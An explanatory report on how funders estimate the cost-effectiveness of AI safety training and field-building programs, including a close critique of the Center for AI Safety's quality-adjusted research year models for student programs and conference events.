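# Cost-Effectiveness Models of AI Safety Training and Field-Building Programs

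## How a training program's cost per researcher is calculated

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. It is small and young, and philanthropists who want it to grow spend heavily on recruiting and training people. Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder, has an open call for proposals titled *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. The call describes training and mentorship programs as ones that teach relevant skills, connect newcomers with mentors and colleagues, or give them a career opening. Its examples are BlueDot's online courses, MATS's research fellowship in Berkeley, California, and ML4Good's in-person bootcamps around the world. Prizes, conferences and student groups often serve the same purpose, and all of these can be called "field-building programs."

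The cost per participant varies widely between programs. For its autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS (2026) offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month for ten weeks, or about $30,000 per fellow before housing, meals and travel. Kairos (2026), which runs a remote research mentorship program called SPAR, has mostly built programs in which each additional participant adds little cost, and it expected to take well over 500 people in SPAR's latest round. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from the field's research fellowships in 2026.

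Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its team that funds this kind of program, which now focuses mostly on AI, gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to team member Asya Bergal in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Coefficient Giving has since given Kairos alone $50 million for two years. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does both research and field-building, lists other funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

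Funders need a common unit to compare programs as different as a fellowship for thirty people and an online course for three thousand. Arjmand, in *How We Work, #1*, explains why the charity evaluator GiveWell uses one: if one program saves a life for $50,000 and another for $5,000, the same gift does ten times as much good at the second. A common unit also lets a funder set a minimum standard and reject programs that fall below it. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes this practice at Coefficient Giving's careers fund, which is not specific to AI. The fund received 474 applications, and for the type of program it ended up supporting most often, Coefficient Giving asked how many moves into high-impact careers each unit of budget would produce. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has published models of several field-building programs, adds that when two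 organizations disagree about a program, an explicit model can show them which assumption they disagree about and how much it matters.

Some decisions are made without such numbers. Bergal's case for field-building starts from the claim that a person who brings one equally talented friend into the field for life has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution. She also says that she has no rigorous method for comparing this work with doing research directly. The doubling only happens if the friend would not have entered the field anyway, and most of the difficulty in costing a program comes from determining whether that is true.

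### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Suppose a program spends $1 million training 50 people, and some years later 40 of them work in AI safety. Suppose also that 30 of those 40 would have ended up in the field even if the program had never existed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per participant | $1,000,000 ÷ 50 | $20,000 |
| Cost per placement | $1,000,000 ÷ 40 | $25,000 |
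| Cost per additional researcher | $1,000,000 ÷ (40 − 30) | $100,000 |

Cost per participant is a budgeting figure that doesn't measure outcomes. Cost per placement uses the placement rate, the share of alumni later found working in the field, here 80%. It is the easiest outcome figure to produce because a program can look up its alumni, but it includes people who would have entered the field anyway. The third measure, cost per additional researcher, counts only people who work in AI safety because of the program. It therefore requires an estimate of how many would have done so without the program, a scenario evaluators call the counterfactual. The fourth measure, the Center for AI Safety's cost per quality-adjusted research year (QARY), replaces the head count with years of research weighted by who does the work, on what topic and how soon.

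All three results in the table describe the same program in the same year, but the largest is five times the smallest. If one organization reports "$25,000 per researcher" and another reports "$100,000 per researcher", readers can't tell which is more cost-effective without knowing which measure each used.

The general formula for the third measure is:

cost per additional researcher = C ÷ (N × (p₁ − p₀))

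C is the program's total cost and N is the number of participants. The entry rate with the program, p₁, is the share of participants who go on to work in the field. The entry rate without it, p₀, is the share of those same people who would have done so without the program. In the example, p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.6, so the program adds 50 × 0.2 = 10 researchers. Using the entry rate for computer science graduates in general, which is close to zero, would underestimate p₀, because people who apply to an AI safety fellowship and are selected are already far more likely than their classmates to end up in AI safety.

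Small errors in p₀ can change the result a lot because the formula divides by a difference. A 10% error in the accounts changes the result by only about 10%. But if p₀ is 0.7 instead of 0.6, the program has added five researchers at $200,000 each. If p₀ is 0.5, it has added fifteen at about $67,000 each. If p₀ is 0.8, it has added none, and the cost per additional researcher has no finite value, even though the placement rate is still 80%.

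The two measures can also rank programs differently. Suppose a second program also spends $1 million on 50 people, but recruits people who had barely heard of AI safety. Only 20 of them enter the field, and five of those would have done so anyway. Its cost per placement is $50,000, twice the first program's, but its cost per additional researcher is about $67,000, a third lower. Żurek makes the same point about real fellowships, noting that those that admit people without a strong prior commitment may keep fewer of them in the field but have more room to change what they do. Placement figures therefore need careful interpretation. For example, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, which is a good placement rate but doesn't measure p₀.

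The formula can also be written as the cost per placement divided by the share of placements that the program caused. In the invented case, that is $25,000 divided by a quarter, or $100,000. Grantmakers often work this way, starting from an observed total and subtracting a percentage, which would be 75% in the invented case. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025), written by its global health and wellbeing staff and not its AI team, gives the example of a charity that raises money for other charities. The charity had spent about $300,000 and raised about $800,000. A survey of its donors suggested that 15% of the money came from people who had already encountered the idea of effective giving elsewhere, so the staff cut the total by 15% and arrived at $2.27 raised per dollar spent. This cleared their bar of $2, but a 25% cut would have brought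 the figure down to exactly $2, so the decision depended at least as much on the survey as on the accounts.

The formula also omits acceleration, meaning that someone who would have entered the field anyway enters it sooner or better prepared. Julian Hazell, an AI governance grantmaker whom Bergal quotes, thinks he would probably have found his way into the work regardless, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. The formula doesn't count people like him, so if the invented program brought each of its 30 inevitable entrants forward by six months, the $100,000 figure leaves out 15 extra years of work. The formula can also overstate a program's effect, because it attributes each additional researcher entirely to one program, even where several contributed to the same career, and assumes that the job an alumnus takes would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

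### Average and marginal cost

The $100,000 in the example is an average over everything the program spent. A donor deciding whether to give more needs the marginal figure, which is what additional money would achieve. GiveWell (2021) illustrates the difference with a charity that distributes malaria nets. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. Another $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but for a donor who gives after the first $1 million, the cost is $8,000 per life.

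The marginal cost of nets is higher than the average, but for training programs it could be higher or lower. Suppose the invented program can add ten places for $120,000, because it already has its staff and building. Each new place costs $12,000 instead of $20,000, but the places go to applicants who previously just missed selection. If one of the ten enters the field because of the program, the marginal cost per additional researcher is $120,000, which is higher than the average. If three do, it is $40,000. Lower-ranked applicants may be less likely to succeed in the field, which would shrink the difference between p₁ and p₀, but they may also be less likely to have reached it unaided, which would widen the difference.

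Kidd's appeal for 2026 funding raises such a marginal question. MATS was then supporting 100 fellows twice a year, and he wanted money to raise each cohort to 120 and add a third in the autumn. The past record of the 100 is evidence about the extra 20, but not an estimate of what they would achieve. Kidd also describes MATS as already well funded by Coefficient Giving. If a large funder would have covered the gap, a small donor's gift mostly frees the large funder's money for its next-best use, and that use is what the donor has in effect paid for. GiveWell calls this "funging". It is a counterfactual about the money, unlike p₀, which concerns the people.

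Even careful funders often publish averages. GiveWell shows donors the weighted average cost-effectiveness of its recent grants, though it says the page would ideally show the cost-effectiveness of whatever the next donation would fund. It judged that a figure that changed every few million dollars would be confusing and hard to maintain.

### Estimates made before and after

Funders usually need an estimate of the cost per researcher before the program has run, when the number of participants (N) and the total cost (C) are planned figures and both entry rates are guesses. Afterwards, evaluators can get C from the accounts, N from attendance records, and p₁, the entry rate with the program, by tracing alumni. Nobody ever observes the most important input, p₀, which is the entry rate without the program. The later estimate is therefore better than the forecast on C, N and p₁, but may be no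 better on p₀.

Reviewing estimates after a grant is made is still useful. GiveWell finalizes its estimate shortly before making a grant and does not recalculate it when its model changes, but it has begun to compare grants with its original expectations two to three years later. Open Philanthropy's staff similarly reviewed a grant for a trial of a tuberculosis drug. More than a year after making it, they thought they should have estimated the chance of success at closer to 30% than 40%, and how much their money sped up adoption at closer to three years than one. These errors had opposite effects, but on balance the grant looked better than it had at the start.

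Forecasts and results also get mixed up, particularly when a program is growing fast. Kairos found about 80 past participants who now hold full-time jobs at organizations it regards as core to AI safety, using an AI agent to search and then checking each person by hand. Those 80 were trained on earlier and much smaller budgets, when Kairos had a staff of three or fewer, while the $50 million grant will pay for people who have not been trained yet. Dividing the grant by 80 gives $625,000 per person, which is meaningless because the cost and the outcomes have to belong to the same cohorts. Enough time also has to pass for the outcomes to arrive. Kairos used to think its most promising participants took one to three years to start having an impact, and now thinks they take five to nine months.

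Kairos acknowledges that the counterfactual is harder to establish than the placements. It believes that its programs were the main cause in a large fraction of cases, partly because many of the 80 had not been through any other organization's programs. This is decent evidence that no other program was responsible, but weaker evidence about p₀, because a person can also find the field through a friend, a book or the news.

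### Why the models stop at researchers

Funders support these programs to lower the risk of catastrophe from AI, and training more researchers is a means to that end. The natural measure would therefore be cost per unit of risk removed. The Center for AI Safety considered measuring in basis points of existential risk (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point) and agreed that this would make very different projects easier to compare. It decided against it because converting research into reduced risk would require strong assumptions. Data can, however, inform estimates of how many people a program reaches and what they go on to work on, and it arrives soon enough for the people running the program to act on it.

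GiveWell distinguishes outputs, which a charity can count, from outcomes, which donors care about. A delivered net is an output that costs about $6, and a life saved through nets is an outcome that costs about $5,500. GiveWell can estimate outcomes from outputs because malaria kills enough people every year for researchers to measure how much nets help. There is no equivalent record for an AI catastrophe, which may happen once or never. Training an additional researcher is more like delivering a net than saving a life, and estimating how much that researcher reduces the risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgment.

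A head count treats every entrant as a gain, but Bergal lists ways field-building can do harm, including misrepresenting the key ideas to wide audiences and empowering people who make the field worse. Her best guess is that the good has clearly outweighed the bad, but the cost per researcher would be the same if it had not. A measure based on research also gives no value to anything else. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that its unit implicitly gives zero credit to the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, so a course that trained excellent regulators would appear to have achieved nothing. One partial remedy it suggests is to set an exchange rate between research years and other goods, so that a funder who pays for both does so consistently.

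## The Center for AI Safety's model of student programs

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety published what appears to be the first detailed public model of how much research a field-building program produces per dollar. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies the model to four student programs, and a companion post applies it to prizes and conference events for professionals. The results for student programs range from 4.7 QARYs per $1 million for the Atlas Fellowship to 340, about 70 times as many, for an undergraduate stipend program.

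The four programs are:

- The Atlas Fellowship, which gave talented high school students a ten-day program in California and a scholarship. The announcement that launched it, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022), offered $50,000 each to about 100 students.
- MLSS, the Center's own summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates. By the time of the model, the Center had already replaced it with another course, which it expected to be more cost-effective.
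- A student group at a top university. This one is a composite of real groups, like those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, that spend a lot and engage their members closely.
- Undergraduate stipends from the ML Safety Student Scholarship, which pays undergraduates who have an opening to do safety research.

The modelers treated all four programs as if they had not yet run, so costs and attendance are uncertain inputs and every result is an expected value. Many of the figures, however, come from recent rounds of the programs.

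### What counts as a research year

One QARY is a full-time year (50 weeks of 40 hours) from a research scientist who is about as able as the average machine learning researcher, is at the peak of their productivity, and works now, on a topic as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness. That topic concerns AI models that keep working when someone feeds them inputs built to fool them. Few real careers match this description, so the model multiplies each year of work by a weight for every respect in which it differs, and adds up the result over the 60 years after the program starts:

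QARYs per participant = E × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · s(t) dt

| Symbol | Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| E | Scientist-equivalence | Weight of an hour's work by role: scientist 1, professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| A | Ability | Research ability, where the average in machine learning is 1 |
| h(t) | Hours | Share of a full research year that the person works at time t |
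| r(t) | Relevance | Weight of the topic, where adversarial robustness is 1 |
| p(t) | Productivity | Output relative to the person's own peak |
| d(t) | Time discount | Value of research at time t relative to research today |
| s(t) | Staying | Probability that the person still works in AI |

Scientist-equivalence, ability and relevance are exchange rates that the modelers must choose. If a topic has a relevance of 10, for example, the modelers would give up ten hours of a person's work on adversarial robustness to get one hour of that person's work on the topic. The formula holds ability and scientist-equivalence constant over a career, so they are outside the integral.

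The model counts an hour from a professor as much as ten hours from a scientist or a hundred from an engineer. In a forum reply, the modelers defended the tenfold gap between a scientist and a PhD student by saying that few PhD students become scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. They did not discuss engineers, whose weight of 0.1, a tenth of a scientist's, looks low in a field where much of the work is running experiments on large models.

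A program's benefit is the participants' total QARYs with the program minus their total without it, so a program can add QARYs by changing any of the seven factors. Someone who would have entered the field anyway still adds QARYs if the program moves them to a more relevant topic, improves their chance of a senior job or gets them started sooner. The formula for cost per additional researcher leaves such people out. The modelers therefore have to guess several things about participants' careers without the program, including whether they would have entered the field.

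### The ten-student example

The Center's first example is a hypothetical program that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each student graduates in two years and then does research until retiring, 60 years from now. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so their scientist-equivalence is 0.02. They have average ability, always work at their peak and never leave AI. The example applies no time discount. The program leads them to work on adversarial robustness instead of topics that the Center considers to have limited relevance to safety, which get a weight of 0.

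With the program, each student produces 0.02 × 1 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs.

Without it, each produces 0.02 × 1 × 0 = 0 QARYs.

Ten students therefore add 11.6 QARYs. Dividing by the budget in millions (0.2) gives 58 QARYs per $1 million, or about $17,000 per QARY. (The career also lasts 58 years, but that is a coincidence.)

The program adds a fifth of a safety researcher for $200,000, or $1 million per additional researcher. The cost per QARY is 58 times smaller only because each of those researchers works for 58 years. A student's chance of becoming a scientist is 2% with or without the program, so the whole benefit comes from the change of research topic.

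### Four programs, stage by stage

The modelers then replace the example's assumptions with their estimates for the real programs, a few at a time. They first change the budgets and numbers of participants, keeping 1.16 QARYs per participant. Dividing a program's total QARYs at this stage by 1.16 therefore gives its approximate number of participants.

| | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Stipends |
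|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $9,000,000 | $330,000 | $350,000 | $50,000 |
| Fixed costs within it | $1,360,000 | $4,800 | $68,000 | $1,900 |
| Participants (approximate) | 112 | 55 | 155 | 24 |
| Cost per participant | $80,000 | $6,000 | $2,300 | $2,100 |

The figure for Atlas is consistent with the roughly 100 places in its launch announcement. For the student group, the model counts only students who are new that year, who make up about a third of those who participate meaningfully.

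The next table follows the four programs to the final results, in QARYs per $1 million.

| Stage | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Career odds and scientist-equivalence | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

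The second stage replaces the flat 2% with a probability for each step toward a research job. A student has to pursue technical safety work seriously, for example by getting a research internship, may then enter a top PhD program, and finally has to get a job at a strong research institution. The model multiplies the probabilities along each path and weights the final job by role. It values a PhD student at 0.1 of a scientist during the degree and about 0.67 afterwards, averaged over the jobs the student might get. Professorships could account for most of that 0.67, since even a 5% chance of one contributes 0.5.

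This stage helps the stipends most, multiplying their result by 4.6, as if the 2% chance in the example had become about 9%. The equivalent figure is about 5% for Atlas, 3% for MLSS and slightly under 2% for the student group. Because the modelers were unsure about Atlas's figures, they deliberately leaned towards optimism here, in particular by assuming that its alumni would do much better without a PhD than alumni of the other programs.

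The ability adjustment in the third stage makes little difference. The modelers put the average Atlas student at about 1.1, members of the student group and stipend holders at about 1, MLSS students at about 0.9, and PhD students in the student group at 1.5. They also assume that a program has to accept weaker students as it grows. These ranges are narrow for a field in which a few people produce much of the best work. The modelers explain that it might be reasonable to say researchers differ by several orders of magnitude once they have publication records, but that nobody can predict those differences with much confidence while they are still undergraduates or high school students.

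Most of the increase at this stage comes from relevance. Earlier stages of the model assume that every participant works on adversarial robustness. This stage assumes that participants can work on topics the Center rates more highly, and that some students drift away from those topics after their PhDs. Together, the changes to relevance and ability multiply Atlas's result by about nine, the stipends' by about seven, the student group's by about six and MLSS's by about four. MLSS gains least because the modelers thought the course made little difference to what its students would go on to study.

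One forum reader asked whether Atlas gains so much because the modelers assumed that its students would otherwise have done no useful AI work. Nobody answered publicly, although much of Atlas's score depends on the answer. The question concerns p₀, the entry rate without the program, which is especially hard to estimate for Atlas because a 16-year-old could enter many careers, most of them unrelated to AI.

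The final stage cuts every result by a factor of between 20 and 70, because researchers early in their careers produce less, some leave AI, and later research counts for less. The model reduces the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, a rate that the modelers admit is contested. At that rate, research eight years from now, roughly when today's undergraduates would finish a PhD, is worth about a sixth of research today. A full career that starts today is worth about 4.5 years of present research, one that starts in two years is worth 2.9, and one that starts in eight years is worth 0.75. In the ten-student example, the discount alone would reduce the result from 58 QARYs per $1 million to 2.9 and raise the cost of a QARY from $17,000 to about $350,000.

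The estimate for the student group falls the least at this stage, by a factor of about 20, because some of its members are already PhD students and will produce research soon. The estimates for MLSS and the stipends fall by a factor of about 50. The estimate for Atlas falls by a factor of about 70 because its students are the youngest.

The modelers concluded that no single factor explains the ranking, but cost per participant comes close. The four programs are already in their final order after the first stage, when cost per participant is the only difference between them, and none of the later adjustments changes that order. Dividing the final totals by the number of participants gives a different order:

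| | QARYs per participant | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Stipends | 0.7 | $2,100 |
| Atlas | 0.4 | $80,000 |
| Student group | 0.3 | $2,300 |
| MLSS | 0.1 | $6,000 |

In this model, an Atlas student is worth slightly more than a member of the student group and over three times as much as an MLSS student. Atlas comes last because it spends so much on each student. If every participant received the advertised $50,000, scholarships took up about $5.6 million of the $9 million. Without them, Atlas would have produced about 13 QARYs per $1 million if the same students had still come, which is still less than MLSS. The modelers noted that using recent figures might disadvantage Atlas, which was about to reduce its payments to participants.

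### Comparison with paying researchers directly

To judge whether any of the four programs is a good use of money, and not just how they rank, the modelers added two hypothetical baselines in which a funder pays for research directly. In one, the funder pays a research scientist $500,000 for one year. In the other, the funder pays a PhD student $50,000 a year for five years. Both researchers work on trojans, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in an AI model and can trigger later. The Center gives this topic a relevance of 10 and assumes that without the money, both would work on something with a relevance of 0. The modelers also assume that both are ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher, and that the benefit stops when the funding does.

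| | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | $2,900 |
| Scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | $6,000 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | $7,000 |
| PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | $29,000 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | $52,000 |
| Atlas | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 | $210,000 |

A reader on the forum found it odd that one scientist working for one year should produce 84 research years, and the modelers confirmed another reader's guess about the cause. The model treats the scientist as ten times as able as average and the topic as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so the year counts as 100 before any other adjustment. The model also discounts later research by 20% a year, which lowers the total to about 90. The scientist is slightly below peak productivity, which accounts for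 most or all of the remaining drop to 84.

A QARY is a unit of value, and a calendar year of someone's work can be worth 84 QARYs or almost none, so "$2,900 per QARY" doesn't mean that $2,900 pays for a year of work.

The value of the PhD student's five years starts at 5 × 10 × 10 × 0.1 = 50, where 0.1 is the weight for PhD students. In their forum reply, the modelers roughly explained the drop from 50 to the published 8.7. They said a student halfway through a PhD is about half as productive as at their peak, and the time discount halves the value again, roughly, which leaves 12.5. They added that correcting the errors in these rough numbers gives 8.4, close to the published figure. But the discount multiplies the value by about 0.6 on average over the five years, so a result of 8.7 requires the student's productivity to average about 0.3 of its peak, well below the half in the reply.

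The scientist costs ten times as much per year as the student and gets ten times the weight, so those differences cancel. The fivefold gap between 170 and 35 comes entirely from the student's lower productivity and the longer wait.

The modelers describe the student group and the stipends as competitive with funding researchers directly. Whether they are depends on what the funder could buy instead. The comparison favors the baselines by assuming scientists with ten times the average ability, while the students are close to average. A scientist of average ability would yield only about 17 QARYs per $1 million, slightly less than MLSS and an eighth of what the student group yields. The comparison also favors the baselines by assuming that the money moves someone from irrelevant work to highly relevant work. Most scientists who apply for safety funding presumably care about safety already,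 and paying one who would have worked on trojans anyway adds nothing. On the other hand, the model ignores the possibility that some scientists may stay on the topic after the money runs out. The baseline of 170 is best read as the value of moving one exceptional scientist to highly relevant work for a year, which few funders could count on achieving.

### Where the inputs came from

The default values come from surveys of practitioners and from the judgment of the Center's staff. The modelers say that most of the assumptions came second-hand "following a short moment of thought", and that they then adjusted them ad hoc to make them consistent with one another and to reconcile the views of staff with those of outsiders. They also redefined some of the inputs after the practitioners had answered, so some answers may be based on slightly different definitions from those the model now uses.

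The modelers never discussed the inputs for Atlas with its key organizers, who were too busy when contacted. They thank Jonas Vollmer, one of Atlas's founders, for feedback, so somebody at Atlas probably saw the post or a draft of it, but that doesn't mean Atlas supplied the figures. The inputs for Atlas, which had the largest budget and the worst result, therefore deserve the least trust. The modelers made optimistic assumptions to compensate, which makes it less likely that they underrated Atlas, but they could only do this for factors they thought to consider.

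The Center for AI Safety published its model's code and a spreadsheet, *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models*, which defines the inputs, gives their values, and has a separate tab for the most contentious ones. This is more than most programs offer, and it lets anyone who disagrees with a value change it and rerun the model.

Even so, it is hard to tell which inputs are data and which are opinion. The forum reader who asked about Atlas also asked what the estimates for different types of researcher were based on and how the modelers had estimated the differences in ability. The reader also asked which of the important inputs behind each main result reflected the Center's own views and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. No one publicly answered these questions either. Budgets and attendance can come from records, and the chance that an undergraduate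 becomes a professor could at least start from statistics on past graduates. But the relevance of a topic is a matter of opinion, and the model uses the Center's opinion throughout. An organization that thought adversarial robustness more important than trojans would get different results for the same programs.

A reader who examined the published code found that every ability value was set to 1, and that running the code gave an average ability of 1 in all the models. The reader asked where the tenfold ability of the scientist and the PhD student came from, but nobody replied. The discrepancy would matter little for the student programs, because abilities there are close to 1 except for those of the PhD students in the student group. It matters a great deal for the baselines, because a scientist with an ability of 1 would produce about 8.4 QARYs instead of 84. Either the factor of ten enters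 the calculation somewhere the reader didn't look, or the published code differs from the version that produced the published results. The first explanation seems more likely, because the modelers' own account of the 84 depends on the factor of ten.

### The robustness tests

The modelers tested how far their results would move if some of the less controversial inputs were wrong. They ran four tests, raising and lowering a different set of inputs in each:

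| Test | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Gap in scientist-equivalence between scientists and other roles | about 3.2 times |
| Labor costs | about 1.8 times for fixed hours, 1.3 times for wages |
| Other fixed costs | about 3.2 times |
| Chance that a graduate gets a job as a scientist, professor or engineer | about 1.3 times |

The Center for AI Safety called the results surprisingly stable. A program's cost-effectiveness changed by a factor of 3.2 or more in only one case, the student group in the test of scientist-equivalence. This was probably because that test changes the value of the PhD students already in the group.

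A result can change by a factor of three and still count as stable in these tests, but the stipends beat the student group by a factor of only 2.4, and the funded scientist beats it by a factor of only 1.2. The tests therefore support the conclusion that the student group does much better than Atlas, which it beats by a factor of thirty, but they don't show whether it does better or worse than paying a scientist.

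Some of the changes were also small compared with the real uncertainty. The test changed the chance that a given undergraduate becomes a professor by a third, but that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Because the model multiplies by this chance and then by ten, such an error would carry through almost in full to the estimated value of anyone whose value lies mainly in that possibility. The test of fixed costs was bound to have little effect on MLSS, whose fixed costs make up about 1.5% of its budget. The tests also change one kind of input at a time, although the people who chose the inputs could have been too optimistic about several at once. The modelers examined the two inputs with the largest effect, relevance and the discount rate, separately from these tests.

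### Use of the model since 2023

The Center doesn't appear to have published an updated version of the models. It said in July 2023 that they had helped it evaluate programs. A reader later asked whether the results had changed which programs it ran, or whether it still relied on the approach, but the Center did not answer publicly. It still works on field-building, and its *Field Building Projects* describes workshops, competitions, social events, fellowships and online resources, but not how the Center chooses between them.

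Atlas closed in November 2023, four months after the model appeared, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* entry. The entry lists $10 million in funding, half from Open Philanthropy and half from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The organizers said they closed it because funding had become less reliable, the programs had achieved less than they expected, and some of the staff thought they could do more good by working in AI safety themselves. The second reason is consistent with the model's low estimate but doesn't test it, because Atlas wasn't meant only to produce safety researchers. Open Philanthropy described its grant as a way to help talented students pursue "highly impactful careers", so Atlas would count a student who went into biosecurity or government as a success, while the model would assign that outcome no value.

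The clearest later use of the model was at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports effective altruism groups and had also begun to support university AI safety groups. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) planned a separate organization for the AI safety groups and cited the Center for AI Safety's models as early evidence that such field-building was particularly cost-effective. In April 2024, CEA advertised for a second co-founder and linked to the model of student programs in the post.

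The student group's estimate of 140 QARYs per $1 million is weak evidence about the new organization, because it comes mostly from the judgment of people who already believed in field-building. It also describes one expensive group at a top university, with PhD students among its members, while the new organization would support groups of many kinds. A small group of undergraduates elsewhere might cost much less, but it would lack PhD students, who contribute research soonest.

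Covarrubias ranked the Center's models among the most detailed so far, along with some internal ones from the research organization Rethink Priorities, but he still found them "pretty simplistic". He suspected that they missed spillovers, or benefits to people outside the program. For example, a student group might persuade a professor to take up a safety topic, and the professor might then supervise students who never attended a meeting. With professors weighted at 10, one such case could outweigh a year's intake of undergraduates. He wanted a moderately detailed model of outreach to professors and graduate students. Having built cost-effectiveness models at Rethink Priorities, he thought one person could do it part-time in under two months.

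The modelers ended their post by urging anyone who disagreed to publish a rival model, but few people seem to have done so. In April 2026, in the comments on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a member of the funding platform Manifund pointed to an analysis he had co-written on the cost-effectiveness of YouTube channels about AI safety, and said that Manifund had no others in preparation. Another commenter blamed the incentives, arguing that it takes a thick skin to criticize people in such a close-knit field, and that large funders such as Open Philanthropy have little to gain from exposing their analyses to criticism because they will get their money whether or not they publish.

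## The Center for AI Safety's model of conference events, and the assumptions that drive both models

The Center's companion post, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), applies the same unit and formula to three events for people who already do machine learning research. The estimates are much higher than those for student programs. A conference social is estimated to produce 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, or about $34 per QARY, compared with 340 QARYs per $1 million for the best student program.

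The three events are:

- The Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition at a top machine learning conference for research on trojans.
- The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Researchers submitted papers, and the Center gave awards to some who added an appendix on existential risk.
- The ML Safety Social, an informal gathering, also at NeurIPS.

| | Cost | Cost per participant | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | Cost per QARY |
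|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | $5,200 | $15 | 150 | 29,000 | $34 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | $200 | 360 | 3,300 | $300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | $300 | 26 | 390 | $2,600 |
| Scientist funded for one year | $500,000 | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | $6,000 |

The modelers say that low cost per participant is the main reason all three events are more cost-effective than funding a scientist directly. A social can cost $15 per participant because the attendees have already come to NeurIPS, mostly at someone else's expense. The definition of a participant is also broad, covering anyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes or sat through at least one complete presentation at the workshop. The modelers call these counts very rough.

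### How small shifts add up

The modelers assume that a conference event slightly changes what many established researchers work on, and that the change lasts for years. They don't assume that the event turns people into safety researchers.

For the Trojan Detection Challenge, the Center for AI Safety assumes that half of the contenders' research was already on trojans, which it gives a relevance of 10, and half was on topics with a relevance of 0.1. The average relevance of their research before the competition is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05. The Center assumes that 2% of the research moves to trojans afterwards. Half of that 2% was already on trojans, so the average rises only to 5.15. The Center applies this shift to scientists, professors and PhD students, but assumes that engineers return to their previous work.

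A gain of 0.1 on a base of 5.05 would be hard to detect in anyone's list of publications. The modelers note that the gain could come from everyone shifting a little or a few people switching completely, since the formula gives the same result for both.

The post gives a running total for each event as the modelers add assumptions, and dividing each total by the one before it recovers the average inputs:

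| | Participants | Scientist-equivalence | Gain in relevance | Discounted years | QARYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 300 | 2.2 | 0.052 | 4.3 | 150 |
| Workshop | 570 | 2.1 | 0.073 | 4.2 | 360 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 200 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 4.3 | 26 |

Multiplying across a row gives the published result, apart from rounding. The "discounted years" are what remains of a 60-year career after adjusting for productivity, people leaving AI and the lower value of later research.

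The social has the best result despite having the smallest gain in relevance. The social and the workshop do well because of who attends them. The model counts each professor as ten scientists, so an average scientist-equivalence of 2.2 requires about one attendee in six to be a professor. If a professor counted as three scientists instead, the social's result would fall by roughly half. The challenge attracted a much higher share of engineers, each of whom the model counts as a tenth of a scientist.

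### The forum check of the social

A commenter on *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* checked the code for the social and found that the average attendee's relevance rises from 0.206 to 0.2574. The commenter thought this 25% increase was a lot for a social. Almost all of it came from one line of code, which appears to assume that 103 attendees each gain 0.2. The code then divides the total by 400 attendees, which gives an average gain of about 0.051 (103 × 0.2 ÷ 400).

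But elsewhere the code draws the number of attendees from a distribution that averages about 312. The reader suspected one of the two numbers was wrong. If the 103 people are a fixed count, the mismatch makes the social look worse than it should, and the result should be about 28% higher because the same total gain belongs to fewer people. If the modelers meant "about a quarter of those who come", the published figure needs no correction. Either way, any error is small compared with the uncertainty in the 103 and the 0.2.

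The reader also calculated that the social produces about 0.5 QARYs per attendee, counting everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The reader still found this surprising and wondered whether the Center knew of an especially valuable collaboration that began there, but the modelers did not reply.

The estimated total gain of 103 × 0.2, or about 20, is what the model would record if two of the 400 attendees permanently moved all their research from irrelevant topics to one with a relevance of 10. That seems possible for one social, though optimistic. The benefit would be over four times the published figure if the two were professors, but less than a third of it if they were PhD students, who are probably easier to influence.

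The modelers asked people with experience of the events which topics participants worked on before and after, then multiplied the answers by the Center's own relevance weights. They used no records of what attendees did next, and they concede in a footnote that their approach is "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". They recommend comparing participants' research records before and after an event with those of a control group.

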